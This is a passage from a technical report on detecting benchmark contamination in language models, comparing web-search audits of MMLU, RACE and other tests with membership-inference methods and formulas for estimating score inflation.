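Li and colleagues flagged 12.4% of HellaSwag's items, but BenchMarker flagged so few that its rate rounds to 0%. The how-to articles used to build HellaSwag can contain an item's opening and correct ending without containing a test question. A similarity score will flag such an article, but a judge looking for a multiple-choice item probably won't.

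### BenchMarker compared with human searchers

To find out how reliable the tool is, people searched for 229 items on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave, and recorded whether each appeared exactly on any page. A second person repeated 50 of these searches and agreed with the first on 84%. BenchMarker agreed with the human searchers on 71% of the items (accuracy 0.71). Balepur and colleagues report a precision of 0.86, which is the share of flagged items that people also found. They describe recall, the share of exposed items that the tool flagged, as low but do not print it. Their other scores imply these counts:

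| | People found it | People did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMarker flagged it | 69 | 12 |
| BenchMarker did not flag it | 54 | 94 |

Recall was therefore 69 out of 123, or 56%. The counts also give the tool's Cohen's kappa of 0.44, which measures agreement beyond chance. Two searchers who flagged items at random at these rates would agree 49% of the time, and BenchMarker's agreement rate was 44% of the way from 49% to 100%.

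The search caused most of the misses. For 45 of the 54 missed items, Google's search API returned no pages, although people had found the item by hand. Balepur and colleagues note that the API gives only some of the results a person would see. A crude rule that flags an item whenever Google returns anything agreed with people on 73% of items, slightly more often than GPT-5 did. The team kept GPT-5 as the judge because it explains its decisions.

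BenchMarker flagged about 45% of a sample of MMLU's test questions as being online, but some of those flags are wrong. If its precision on MMLU is also 0.86, at least about 39% of the sampled questions are on the public web, and probably more, because BenchMarker misses many copies. That minimum doesn't apply to a particular model's training data, because the developer may have filtered out the pages or collected the data before they appeared.

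Dividing 39% by the recall of 56% does not show that 69% of MMLU is online, because the recall comes from a validation sample that Balepur and colleagues did not draw at random. To be sure of having both kinds, they took up to ten items that the tool had flagged and up to ten unflagged items from each of 12 benchmarks, and recall depends on that mix. In the sample, people found 85% of the flagged items and 36% of the unflagged ones. With those percentages, the tool's recall on a benchmark of 1,000 items would be 70% if it flagged 500 of them, but only about 21% if it flagged 100.

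Crowd workers wrote several of the 12 benchmarks, and items from those may be easier or harder to find than items from MMLU. The sample also seems to come from a different run of the tool, because the final count includes 148 unflagged items and the design allows at most 120.

A sound correction for MMLU would need a new sample. An auditor could draw flagged and unflagged MMLU questions at random, have people search for both, and calculate

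share online = f × p + (1 − f) × m,

where f is the share of questions the tool flags, p is the share of flagged questions that people find, and m is the share of unflagged questions that they find.

### Why the published rates differ

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy M and Karmakar reported a much lower figure for MMLU. They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects and sent the first 150 characters of each question to Tavily, a search service for AI applications. They flagged a question if the top five extracts contained both more than 30% of its 8-grams and the exact text of the correct answer. The table lists their result with the others, including the latest figures from the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public page of results from running Infini-gram mini on eight corpora.

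| Check | Where it looked | What it counted | MMLU | ARC | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Bing results also in Common Crawl, up to October 2023 | METEOR score above 0.75 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 45.8% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Google results | Judge finds a near-exact copy | 45% | 38% | – |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | Five Tavily extracts | Over 30% of 8-grams, plus the answer | 13.8% | – | – |
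| Infini-gram mini monitor | Eight corpora | 80% of 50-character pieces of the question | 9.0–28.4% | 1.8–34.1% | – |

The ARC figures from Li and colleagues and from the monitor are for the harder part of ARC. The C-Eval figure is for its validation questions, and no other check in the table covers C-Eval.

The monitor gives the clearest evidence that the choice of corpus matters, because it applies the same rule to all eight corpora. For MMLU, the contamination rate is 28.4% in DCLM-baseline and between 9.0% and 13.5% in the other seven. Xu and colleagues point out that DCLM-baseline is larger than a single crawl, draws on about ten years of crawls and keeps only high-quality pages. Its higher rate would fit the suspicion that quality filters favour exam pages, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of filtering from those of size and time span.

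The match rate can also change abruptly between crawls. On the monitor, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 0.7% to 74.2% to 7.3% in three successive crawls. Xu and colleagues traced most of its matches in an earlier crawl to one dataset on Hugging Face, so a single upload could cause such a jump. A low rate in one crawl is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on many crawls saw few of the test items.

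The March audit's low rate probably has more to do with its search than with chance, which accounts for only about three percentage points either way in a sample of 513 questions. The query left out the answer, the audit read short extracts instead of whole pages, and a question counted only if the answer appeared word for word. The audit also used Tavily, a weak search engine for this purpose. When Balepur and colleagues paired it with GPT-5, kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.20. Reddy M and Karmakar call their rate a lower bound. Their figures for single subjects are much less reliable. The 66.7% for philosophy, for example, is six questions out of nine.

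The gap between 29.1% and 45% is harder to explain. BenchMarker used a different search engine and a more flexible way of comparing texts, and it searched about two years later, when more copies may have existed, but nobody has tested these differences one at a time. The Common Crawl step is not the cause, because Li and colleagues found only 30.6% of MMLU online before they applied it.

Balepur and colleagues also searched six training corpora for exact matches, but the results barely agreed with those of their human searchers, with kappa between −0.03 and 0.08. They conclude that web search is better at showing whether an item is online. For a model with a known corpus, however, contamination depends on whether the item is in that corpus. An item can be online today and absent from the corpus, so the corpus search may correctly show what the model was trained on even when it disagrees with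 the human searchers.

### Reading comprehension needs a different search

None of these checks covers RACE. Li and colleagues left out reading tests because the passages are too long for a search engine query. Searching for the question alone works poorly, since thousands of exams ask for the best title or the main idea. An auditor can instead search for two or three distinctive sentences from different parts of the passage, then check whether each page found also has the questions and answer key.

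An open corpus removes the limit on length but not the other difficulties. A 300-word passage has 293 8-grams, while a 12-word question has five. If an auditor scores them together, a page with only the story easily exceeds PaLM's 70% threshold, while a page with all the questions and the answer key but no story falls below it. The GPT-3 rule is even more sensitive to long passages. It flagged over 90% of the items in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, whose passages come largely from Wikipedia. A match with a Wikipedia article does not show that the questions leaked.

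For reading tests, Xu and colleagues check only the passage. They find 40.1% of SQuAD dirty in DCLM-baseline, but this figure does not show how many of the matching pages also had the questions or answers. The decon tool scores the question first and compares the passage only if the question matches, so it would miss a page that prints only the Penny Black story.

It is safer to score the passage, each question and the key separately, because only a page that also gives the answers counts as input-and-label contamination. The key may be at the end of the document or in a separate file, so the auditor has to check more than the text around the match.

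Questions that share a passage are also flagged or missed together. RACE has about 3.5 questions per passage, so its 4,934 test questions probably come from about 1,400 passages. Finding one matching page can flag five questions at once, and missing one can leave five exposed questions in the clean subset. An audit should therefore report how many passages it flagged as well as how many questions, and draw any sample by passage.

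The monitor accepts new benchmarks from the public and lets contributors choose which field to search. An auditor could submit RACE's passages and get contamination rates for the indexed corpora without building an index. That would show how many passages are present, but the auditor would still have to look for the questions and answer keys.

### Reworded and translated copies

All these methods work best on copies that keep the original wording. The accounting question could be reworded as "If a firm matches its rivals by giving customers 60 days to pay instead of 30, what is the most likely effect?" This version has the same answer but shares no run of eight words with the original, so none of the four rules would flag it. A judge might recognise the question if the search engine returned the page, but BenchMarker instructs the judge to look for a verbatim or nearly verbatim match. *K2-Horizon*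 states that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

Translation removes even the individual words that the two versions might share. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested whether translated questions still help a model. They fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions plus none, 10%, 50% or all of MMLU's evaluation questions in Arabic, then tested them on the English originals. All four models scored higher as the share of Arabic questions increased. With full exposure rather than none, Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma 3 1B from 22.0% to 28.4%, and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two English-only tests for memorisation mostly failed to detect the exposure.

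The exposed models also had more training, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, so leaked answers may not explain the whole gain. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, and part of its improvement may come from learning how to respond to multiple-choice questions. A better comparison would have been to train the unexposed models on the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test. The experiment also used fine-tuning, in which the leaked questions make up far more of the data than they would in pretraining. The results therefore do not show how much translated pages on the web raise scores, but they give good reason not to assume that a foreign-language copy is harmless. Abbas and colleagues cite work from 2024 that reached a similar result.

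The evidence for reading tests is mixed. On XQuAD, where the model must extract the answer from a given passage, three of the models did better after full exposure, but Mistral's score fell from 0.302 to 0.114. A leaked question is less useful when the answer is already in the passage. XQuAD is only a rough guide to RACE, though, because their formats differ.

The best time to search is before anyone translates or rewrites the text. *MultiSynt/MT* describes a corpus of text translated across 36 languages. For a training experiment, the developers filtered the English source documents first, but they did not filter the corpus they released, so an exam page in the English source could now exist in dozens of languages. A developer who uses that corpus should search the English source documents.

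An auditor who has only the translated text can translate the test items and search again. Two translators rarely choose the same 13 words in a row, so this search needs shorter n-grams and a person to check the matches. Numbers, formulas and proper names often stay the same in translation, so a page in any language that contains, for example, Rowland Hill, Alice and the Penny Black is worth reading.

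## Testing a model for memorised items when its training data is closed

A copy of an item on the web shows only that a model could have learned it. If the developer keeps the training corpus private, an auditor can use membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a given text was in its training data.

The tests an auditor can run depend on the access the developer allows. An auditor can inspect all of an open model, including the numbers it computes internally to produce an answer. Most commercial services now return little more than text.

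| Access needed | Test | Sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Perplexity and Min-K% | The text is unusually easy for the model to predict |
| Token probabilities | Item order and option order | The published order is more probable than shuffled ones |
| Text output | TS-Guessing | The model fills in a hidden wrong option or a missing word |
| Text output | Data Contamination Quiz | The model picks the original from among near copies |
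| Text output | Context shift | Adding related text makes the model's predictions worse |
| Internal activations | Probe | A simple classifier separates test items from unseen ones by the model's internal state |

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a test as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text the model saw in training scores higher than a randomly chosen text it did not see. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

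### Text that is unusually easy to predict

Text that a model has memorised should be easy for it to predict. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

P(d) = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ q(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the text d, and q is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the result would be 3.

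Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because plain prose is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. In *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, Li (2023), who also led the web search for test items, therefore compared benchmarks with a memorised baseline and a clean one, both of the same length and format as the benchmark. For three reading tests with Wikipedia passages, the memorised baseline was Wikipedia text from the years the models' training data covered. The clean baseline was Wikipedia articles created in June and July 2023, after the release of all four models. The test passages had lower perplexity than the clean baseline, most clearly for the larger models. On a sample of the quizzes behind MMLU, dated 2017 to 2023, Li found no relation between perplexity and date, and so no clear sign of contamination.

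The reading result covers only the passages, so at most it shows input-only contamination. The clean baseline is also doubtful, because articles created in mid-2023 are often about new people and events, which makes them harder to predict than the older passages even if the model memorised none of those.

Min-K% looks only at the tokens the model found least likely:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

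E is the k% of tokens in the text with the lowest probabilities. With k at 20, the score for a 300-token passage is the average over its 60 least likely tokens. Even a simple story contains a few words that a new reader would not expect, and a model that has memorised the story should assign them higher probabilities. But general knowledge also raises these probabilities. A model trained on text about the history of stamps will assign a high probability to "Rowland Hill" in the Penny Black story even if the exam was not in its training data.

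Min-K% performs poorly on pretraining data, and *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews the evidence. Duan and colleagues tested this family of methods on Pythia, a set of open models with a public training corpus, and found results barely above chance. They attribute this to the size of the corpus, which the models were trained on roughly once. On models whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions in the training data, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.475 for questions inserted once and 0.496 for questions inserted twice.

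The better published results for membership tests often come from comparing old texts with new ones. WikiMIA is a popular test set of this kind. Braun trained a classifier on it without access to a language model, and the classifier told "seen" from "unseen" texts with about 86% accuracy from the wording alone. A membership test can therefore score well on WikiMIA just by detecting how recent a text is.

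### The order of items and options

Oren and colleagues devised a test that avoids this problem, and Braun calls it the most statistically careful of its kind. The items in a benchmark file usually follow an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. The auditor joins the items into one long text, computes the probability the model assigns to it, and does the same for many shuffled versions. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being more probable than all of 99 shuffled versions.

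The test detects memorisation of the benchmark file, not of individual questions, so a model that had learned every RACE item from separate homework pages would pass. The items also have to be interchangeable, which isn't true of an exam that runs from easy to hard. For RACE, an auditor would have to shuffle whole passages, keeping each passage's questions with it.

Ni and colleagues applied the same idea to the options of a single question. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders. The auditor computes the probability the model assigns to the item in each order and flags the item if the published order has the highest probability.

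Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items that a model has never seen. If the model has no preference among orders, the published one should come first in 1,000 ÷ 24, or about 42 items. Chance alone would usually keep the count between 29 and 54. A count of 120 would therefore be good evidence of exposure somewhere in the benchmark. If the test flags every exposed item, the exposed share e follows from the share flagged, f, and the share it would flag without exposure, c:

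e = (f − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If 120 of 1,000 items (12%) are flagged, and each unexposed item has a 1 in 24 chance of being flagged, then about 82 items (8.2%) were exposed and about 38 were flagged by chance. The result does not show which are which.

The calculation depends on c being 1/24, and exam questions often break that assumption. Teachers tend to list numerical options by size and historical ones by date. A model trained on thousands of exams will assign a higher probability to 12, 15, 18, 21 than to 18, 12, 21, 15, even in a new question. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items have sorted options and the model ranks the sorted order first in 80% of them. The published order then ranks first in 160 of those items and about 33 of the other 800. The auditor would count 193 instead of 42, even though none of the questions were in the model's training data.

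Excluding questions with sorted options or a conventional last option, such as "all of the above", would help. It is better to run the test on new questions that follow the same conventions and use the rate found there as c. The test can also miss real exposure, because a model that learned a question from a page with the options in another order would not be expected to favour the benchmark's order.

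### A comparison on simulated leaks

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, measured how often such tests detect actual exposure. For each of four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they chose 600 MMLU questions that the model answered wrongly and that were harder than average for it to predict. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes, then tested how well each method identified those 300. They report F1, which combines precision and recall.

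| Method | What it checks | F1 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All option orders | Is the published order the most probable of 24? | 78.6–85.1% |
| Pairs of options | The same, with two options at a time | 82.7–86.6% |
| Option generation | Can the model write out the text of an option? | 81.9–88.2% |
| Shortened question | Does it answer correctly from the last seven words? | 50.5–68.6% |

For comparison, flagging all 600 questions would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The shortened question does worse than this for three of the four models. The other methods clearly work, but the test conditions were favourable. Ten passes over 300 questions is much heavier exposure than a few pages in a large corpus. Choosing only questions the model found hard to predict also removes many easy ones that would cause false alarms.

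Those false alarms appeared when Hidayat and colleagues ran option generation on all of MMLU. The subject with the most flagged questions was Moral Scenarios, where every question has the same four options, built from "Wrong" and "Not wrong", so a model can reproduce them for a question it has never seen. Hidayat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that it also affects options such as "True" and "False". Under their strict definition, a question is leaked if at least one model both triggers the flag and answers correctly, and 6,547 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions met it. That count is an unreliable estimate of exposure because it pools the false alarms of several models.

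### Filling in hidden options: the March 2026 audit

Deng and colleagues' TS-Guessing also asks the model to supply missing text, and needs no probabilities. The auditor hides one wrong option, shows the model the rest of the item, says which answer is correct and asks for the exact wording of the hidden option. Hiding a wrong option tests memorisation better than hiding the right one, because someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but will find it harder to work out which wrong answers the examiner invented.

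In their March 2026 audit, Reddy M and Karmakar used this test on the 513 MMLU questions from their web search. They also ran a second version that blanks out the longest content word in the question. They tested six models they call frontier models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Result | Average over six models | Assumed chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden option reproduced exactly | 14.2% | About 0% |
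| At least half of its tokens reproduced | 45.8% | About 5% |
| Missing word reproduced exactly | 47.4% | About 0.002% |
| Flagged on either of the last two | 72.5% | – |

Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the models have memorised most of the sampled questions. Their chance rates do not support this, because they assume guessing with no knowledge. A rate of 0.002% is the chance of picking the right word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Language models, however, learn to predict words from context throughout pretraining. If the blank in the accounting question from MMLU fell at "a similar action taken by all of our ___", most readers would guess "competitors" too.

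Hidden options can be just as easy to guess. Some MMLU questions ask whether two statements are true. If the visible options are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, True", only "False, False" is left. A missing number can be worked out if the options are evenly spaced, and when options share most of their wording, a guess is likely to have a 50% overlap with the hidden one. An exact match on a long and oddly worded distractor would be much better evidence of memorisation, but the audit does not separate long options from short ones.

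The results for DeepSeek-R1 also look wrong. It reproduced at least half of the hidden option in 76.6% of questions, the highest rate of the six, yet never matched an option or a missing word exactly. The other five models found the missing word in 50% to 62% of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar explain this as "distributed memorization", in which the model keeps the content of a question but not its wording. A fault in how the audit processed the answers seems more likely. If the model replied with long explanations, they would often contain half the words of a short option but never match it exactly. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29.2% when it just had to answer MMLU questions, well below GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020.

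The audit also had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, once as a paraphrase and once indirectly, with the main people or things described instead of named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original wording to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The breakdown by subject gives 66.0% for the original wording, so the drop on the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. Because of this conflict, GPT-4o's own apparent gain of 8.9 points on the paraphrases deserves little weight.

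Memorisation would produce a drop, but so would other causes. Replacing a name with a description adds a step of reasoning, and an automatic rewrite can make a question vaguer or change its answer. Law questions, which depend on exact facts, had one of the two largest drops, at 19.8 points. With about 16 questions per subject, that is roughly three more wrong answers per model. To separate these explanations, the audit would have needed to reword questions the models could not have seen and measure the drop on those as well.

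### How a matched control can remove the signal

A matched control is material that resembles the test items but that the model cannot have seen, put through the same check. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference a matched control can make. It tested whether decision models, which return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text, had memorised a public set of location descriptions.

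Wongso and colleagues used the Data Contamination Quiz, devised by Golchin and Surdeanu. In the quiz, the model sees an original text and three altered versions, and must pick the one that appears word for word in a public dataset. For an exam, the original might be the Penny Black question about Alice's motive, alongside three paraphrases. For the locations, Wongso and colleagues changed the fifth decimal place of the coordinates and moved the distances to nearby places by 0.1 km. As a control, they made a second quiz from 200 unpublished descriptions, each combining the address of one place with the surroundings of another, and altered these in the same way.

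| Model | Original favoured, published texts | Original favoured, unpublished texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Jev-1.14 | 38.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-6 Luna picks the unaltered version of published texts much more often than the 25% expected from guessing, but it does so just as often with texts it cannot have seen, so the result is not evidence of memorisation. Something about the alterations must make them look less natural. For Jev-1.14, the difference of 7.5 points is small enough to be chance (p = 0.16).

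Wongso and colleagues also had to correct for position because GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97% of queries. They put the original in each of the four positions and averaged the results. In another of their tests, GPT-6 Luna classified images 1.1 to 1.5 points more accurately when the labels were in the dataset's original order than when they were shuffled. That test was inconclusive because the difference could come from exposure to the dataset or from the model's preference for certain positions.

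The March audit has no such control, and its headline figure can't be interpreted without one. Suppose the same six models triggered the flag on 60% of newly written questions in MMLU's style. By the formula used for option order, the exposed share would be (0.725 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40, or about 31%. If they triggered it on 72.5%, the exposed share would be zero. Skilled guessing could therefore explain some or all of the result. For a fair comparison, the new questions would need options of similar length, sorted by the same conventions, and the same share of true-or-false formats.

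### The context-shift test

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a test that needs only the model's next token.

1. Take a document from the dataset, give the model the text up to a certain point and record the token it produces next.
2. Repeat this with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front.
3. Count the positions where the extracts turned a wrong prediction into a right one (helped) or a right one into a wrong one (hurt).
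4. Divide the number hurt by the number hurt or helped.

Showing a model extracts from similar documents should help it predict unfamiliar text, because they show the text's vocabulary and style. If the model has memorised the text, it already has the continuation, and the extracts mostly make its predictions worse. For one patent text in the training data of a small Pythia model, the extracts worsened 11 predictions and improved 2, giving a score (the share of affected predictions that got worse) of 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, they worsened 1 and improved 10, a score of 0.09.

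The extracts change the prediction at only about a tenth of positions, so querying every position would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues therefore query only positions where the text repeats a run of words from the extracts, up to 16 per document. A dataset of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

The tests covered 11 open models with known training data and between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. The table compares the method with Min-K% and with CoDeC, an earlier method that uses token probabilities to measure the effect of context.

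| AUC | Min-K% | CoDeC | Context shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | 0.599 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Single documents | 0.580 | 0.856 | 0.780 |
| Whole datasets, exposure assigned at random | 0.879 | 0.951 | 0.858 |

The unseen datasets in the top two rows were mostly newer than the seen ones, a weakness shared with WikiMIA. A classifier that used only the text reached an AUC of 0.718 on whole datasets. Lau and colleagues therefore ran a stricter experiment. They took 16 collections newer than the models' training corpus, fine-tuned 14 models on randomly chosen subsets, and tested whether the methods could identify which collections each model had been fine-tuned on.

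Context shift still worked in that experiment, so it does respond to exposure, but it no longer outperformed Min-K%. Lau and colleagues expected likelihood methods to do well there, because fine-tuning fits a model closely to a small amount of text. Ranking the methods by the top row alone could therefore be misleading.

A smaller experiment gives the clearest evidence for the method. GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming) are so different that a text classifier separates them perfectly. Context shift barely separated them when a model had trained on neither (AUC 0.51) or both (AUC 0.53). When the model had trained on only one, the AUC rose to about 0.95, so the score reflected exposure rather than the difference in subject.

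### No clear signal on frontier models

Lau and colleagues then tested five commercial-scale models through their public services: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The controls were mathematics competition problems and Reddit posts from 2026. MMLU scored at or below the controls on all five models.

This is not evidence that the models never saw MMLU, because the test also failed on text they had very probably seen. On DeepSeek-V3, older Wikipedia text scored 0.42, while the Reddit posts from 2026 scored 0.48. Lau and colleagues suggest that capable models already predict common text so well that extra context changes few of their predictions, so the score depends on a handful of positions.

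The Claude results are unusable. The method relies on prefill, a feature that lets the user write the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Without the extracts, Claude answered as an assistant in about 93% of its replies instead of continuing the document, and it produced the correct token about 1% of the time. Some providers have since withdrawn prefill from newer models.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3, with very different results. The March audit flagged 76.4% of its MMLU questions as memorised, while the context-shift test gave MMLU a score of 0.25, about half that of the controls. These results do not really conflict, because the audit has no unseen questions to show how often it raises false alarms, and the context-shift test could not detect likely exposure in this model. Copies of MMLU are common on the web, so DeepSeek-V3 has probably seen some of the questions,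 but neither study shows how many it remembers.

### Looking inside the model

If a model has memorised an item, its internal state might contain a trace of it even when the output doesn't. Braun looked for such a trace in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and updates. A linear probe, a simple classifier, learns to separate suspect items from reference items using these numbers.

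The probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style, so Braun tests whether it does better than surface differences can explain. He also reads the numbers before the answer appears in the text, because after that point the probe might only detect that the model can answer correctly, which is what contamination is supposed to explain.

The best test case was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Oren and colleagues. They had inserted a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data and left out the rest. The two groups of items should therefore differ only in whether the model was trained on them, and a classifier given only their text did no better than chance at telling them apart.

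The probe found no reliable difference, even for a version of the model trained on the items 50 times. One of four runs first looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its items had been inserted only 7 times, and more exposure should give a stronger signal. The correction for surface differences was also a noisy estimate, and the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for that noise. A different probe might find a difference, but an auditor cannot assume that open weights make memorised items easy to detect.

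### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are harder to test, because the auditor has the question and the answer but not the reasoning text the model trained on. The auditor has to apply the tests to reasoning that the model produces now.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on small models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on half the questions of six mathematics and science benchmarks, together with worked solutions from a stronger model. Min-K% and similar methods reached an AUC of about 0.73. A method that also assumes access to the distribution of the training data reached 0.89.

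Wang and colleagues continued training the models with reinforcement learning on other, clean problems, and the AUC fell for every detection method and every benchmark. It fell further the longer this training lasted, although the models kept much of the score advantage they had gained from the leaked questions. The researchers trace the fall to a part of the training procedure, shared by many reinforcement learning methods, that limits how far each update can move the model and leaves seen and unseen questions with similar probabilities.

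The methods did even worse when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a finished reasoning model on benchmark questions as the last training step. Almost all of them performed close to chance. The fine-tuning also made the model more confident on the half of the benchmark it was not trained on, because those questions resembled the ones it was trained on. Tests that compare the two halves therefore found very little difference.

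Contamination can also happen during reinforcement learning, if the practice problems include test questions. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors were close to random guessing at identifying this kind of contamination. The training rewards correct results without pushing the model towards a fixed text, so there is no particular wording for it to memorise.

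Tao and colleagues' own method, Self-Critique, tests whether a model is stuck in one line of reasoning. It asks the model for a solution, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. For both, it records the entropy at each token, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction was at that point. If the two entropy sequences are very similar, the model was probably trained on the problem. Tao and colleagues report AUC gains of up to 30% over earlier methods on mathematics and logic problems. The method needs token probabilities and a solution of some length, so it is of little use for exam questions that the model answers with a single letter.

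More recently, *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's layers and found that problems used in reinforcement learning leave traces that grow from layer to layer, including a stronger response to small changes in the input. Combining these traces detected contamination better than methods based on output alone. This result is more encouraging than Braun's, but it concerns a different kind of exposure, and the method still requires an open model.

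### Whole datasets, single items and negative results

Most of these tests judge a dataset much better than a single item, because each item gives a weak, noisy signal and averaging over a hundred items cancels much of the noise. Context shift caught only 17.3% of seen documents when tested on single documents, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen ones. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the model has seen 200 of them. At those rates, the test would flag about 35 of the seen items and 40 of the unseen ones. More than half of the flagged items would be unseen, and the supposedly clean remainder would still contain about 165 seen items.

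Evidence from a dataset-level test is ambiguous because the model may have learned the type of question rather than the specific questions. A model trained only on RACE's released training questions might well appear to have memorised the test set. A dataset-level test also cannot show whether the training data included the answer key.

A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. The training data may have contained an item only once, or in translation, or with its options in another order. Later training may have hidden the signs of memorisation without removing the advantage it gives. The test may also be too weak for the model, as it was for DeepSeek-V3.

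An auditor can check whether a test is able to detect memorisation by running it on a positive control, which is similar material that the model has almost certainly seen. For an English exam, this could be questions from a famous past paper that many sites have reprinted for years. If the test cannot separate those from newly written questions, its result for the benchmark is uninformative. If it can, a negative result for the benchmark is some evidence against heavy exposure, but not against one or two exposures, which nearly all these methods miss.

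## Estimating how much contamination raises a score

An auditor may establish that a model was trained on part of a benchmark and still not know how many points it gained. Exposure raises a score only when the model retains the answer to a question it would otherwise have got wrong. A strong model therefore gains little from leaked easy questions, since it would have answered most of them correctly anyway.

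### A simple model of inflation

A short formula shows how these factors combine. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Let p be the accuracy the model would reach without exposure, c the share of items it saw together with their answers, and m the probability that it recalls the answer to an item it saw. Then

inflation = c × m × (1 − p)

The last factor is the share of items the model would get wrong without contamination, because only those items can raise its score. Suppose c is 0.45, the share of MMLU questions that Balepur and colleagues flagged as online, and m is 0.3, a value picked for the example. A model with a true accuracy of 60% then gains 5.4 points, while one with a true accuracy of 90% gains 1.35.

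The formula assumes that exposed items are as hard as the others, that the model recalls hard and easy items equally well, that every recalled answer is right, and that seeing some items does not help with the rest. None of these assumptions holds exactly. A model gains less than the formula predicts if it mostly remembers standard questions it could have solved anyway, and more if practice on leaked questions also helps it with similar ones.

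The assumption that recalled answers are correct doesn't always hold, because some help sites give a distractor as the answer. If r is the share of recalled answers that are correct, the inflation becomes c × m × (r − p). With r at 0.9, a model whose true accuracy is 90% gains nothing from recall, and a more accurate model loses points.

In practice the auditor knows the published score, s, and wants p. Rearranging the original formula gives

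p = (s − c × m) ÷ (1 − c × m)

For a score of 90%, with c at 0.45 and m at 0.3, the true accuracy is 88.4%. If the model recalled every exposed answer (m = 1), the true accuracy would be 81.8%. Under these assumptions, exposure to 45% of the items cannot account for more than about 8 points of a 90% score. Realistic values for c and m are hard to find.

### Comparing flagged and clean items

If the assumptions held, accuracy would be p on clean items and p + m × (1 − p) on exposed items. An auditor could then measure the effect without knowing m by scoring the two subsets separately. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) defines the estimated performance gain as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean subset. This gain equals the share of flagged items times the difference in score between the two subsets, so a 10-point difference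 on a benchmark with 20% flagged items raises the overall score by only 2 points.

Reddy M and Karmakar report gains under the same name in their March 2026 audit of MMLU, but they calculated these gains instead of measuring them, multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed 0.4. Their formula makes the gain grow with accuracy, although a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers for contamination to correct. For the professional subjects, they give an accuracy of 78%, a flagged share of 12.7% and a gain of 4.0 points. These figures can all be true only if the models answered about 105% of the flagged questions correctly.

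OpenAI made a real comparison for GPT-3 in 2020, and it included RACE. The run of matching words needed to flag an item was 13 for RACE, 12 for ARC's harder part and 11 for its easier part. The 95% intervals in the last column follow from the published accuracies and counts by the usual formula for two proportions:

difference ± 1.96 × √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂)

where a is the accuracy on a subset and n the number of items in it.

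| Test | Flagged items | Clean items | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, high school | 47.0% of 1,580 | 46.7% of 1,918 | +0.3 | −3.0 to +3.6 |
| RACE, middle school | 53.0% of 366 | 60.4% of 1,070 | −7.4 | −13.3 to −1.5 |
| ARC, easier part | 77.5% of 89 | 69.8% of 2,179 | +7.7 | −1.2 to +16.6 |
| ARC, harder part | 45.2% of 31 | 51.8% of 1,113 | −6.6 | −24.4 to +11.2 |

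The high-school result shows no sign of inflation. Only the middle-school result has an interval that excludes zero, and GPT-3 did worse on the flagged items in that test. The ARC subsets are too small to show whether contamination raised scores.

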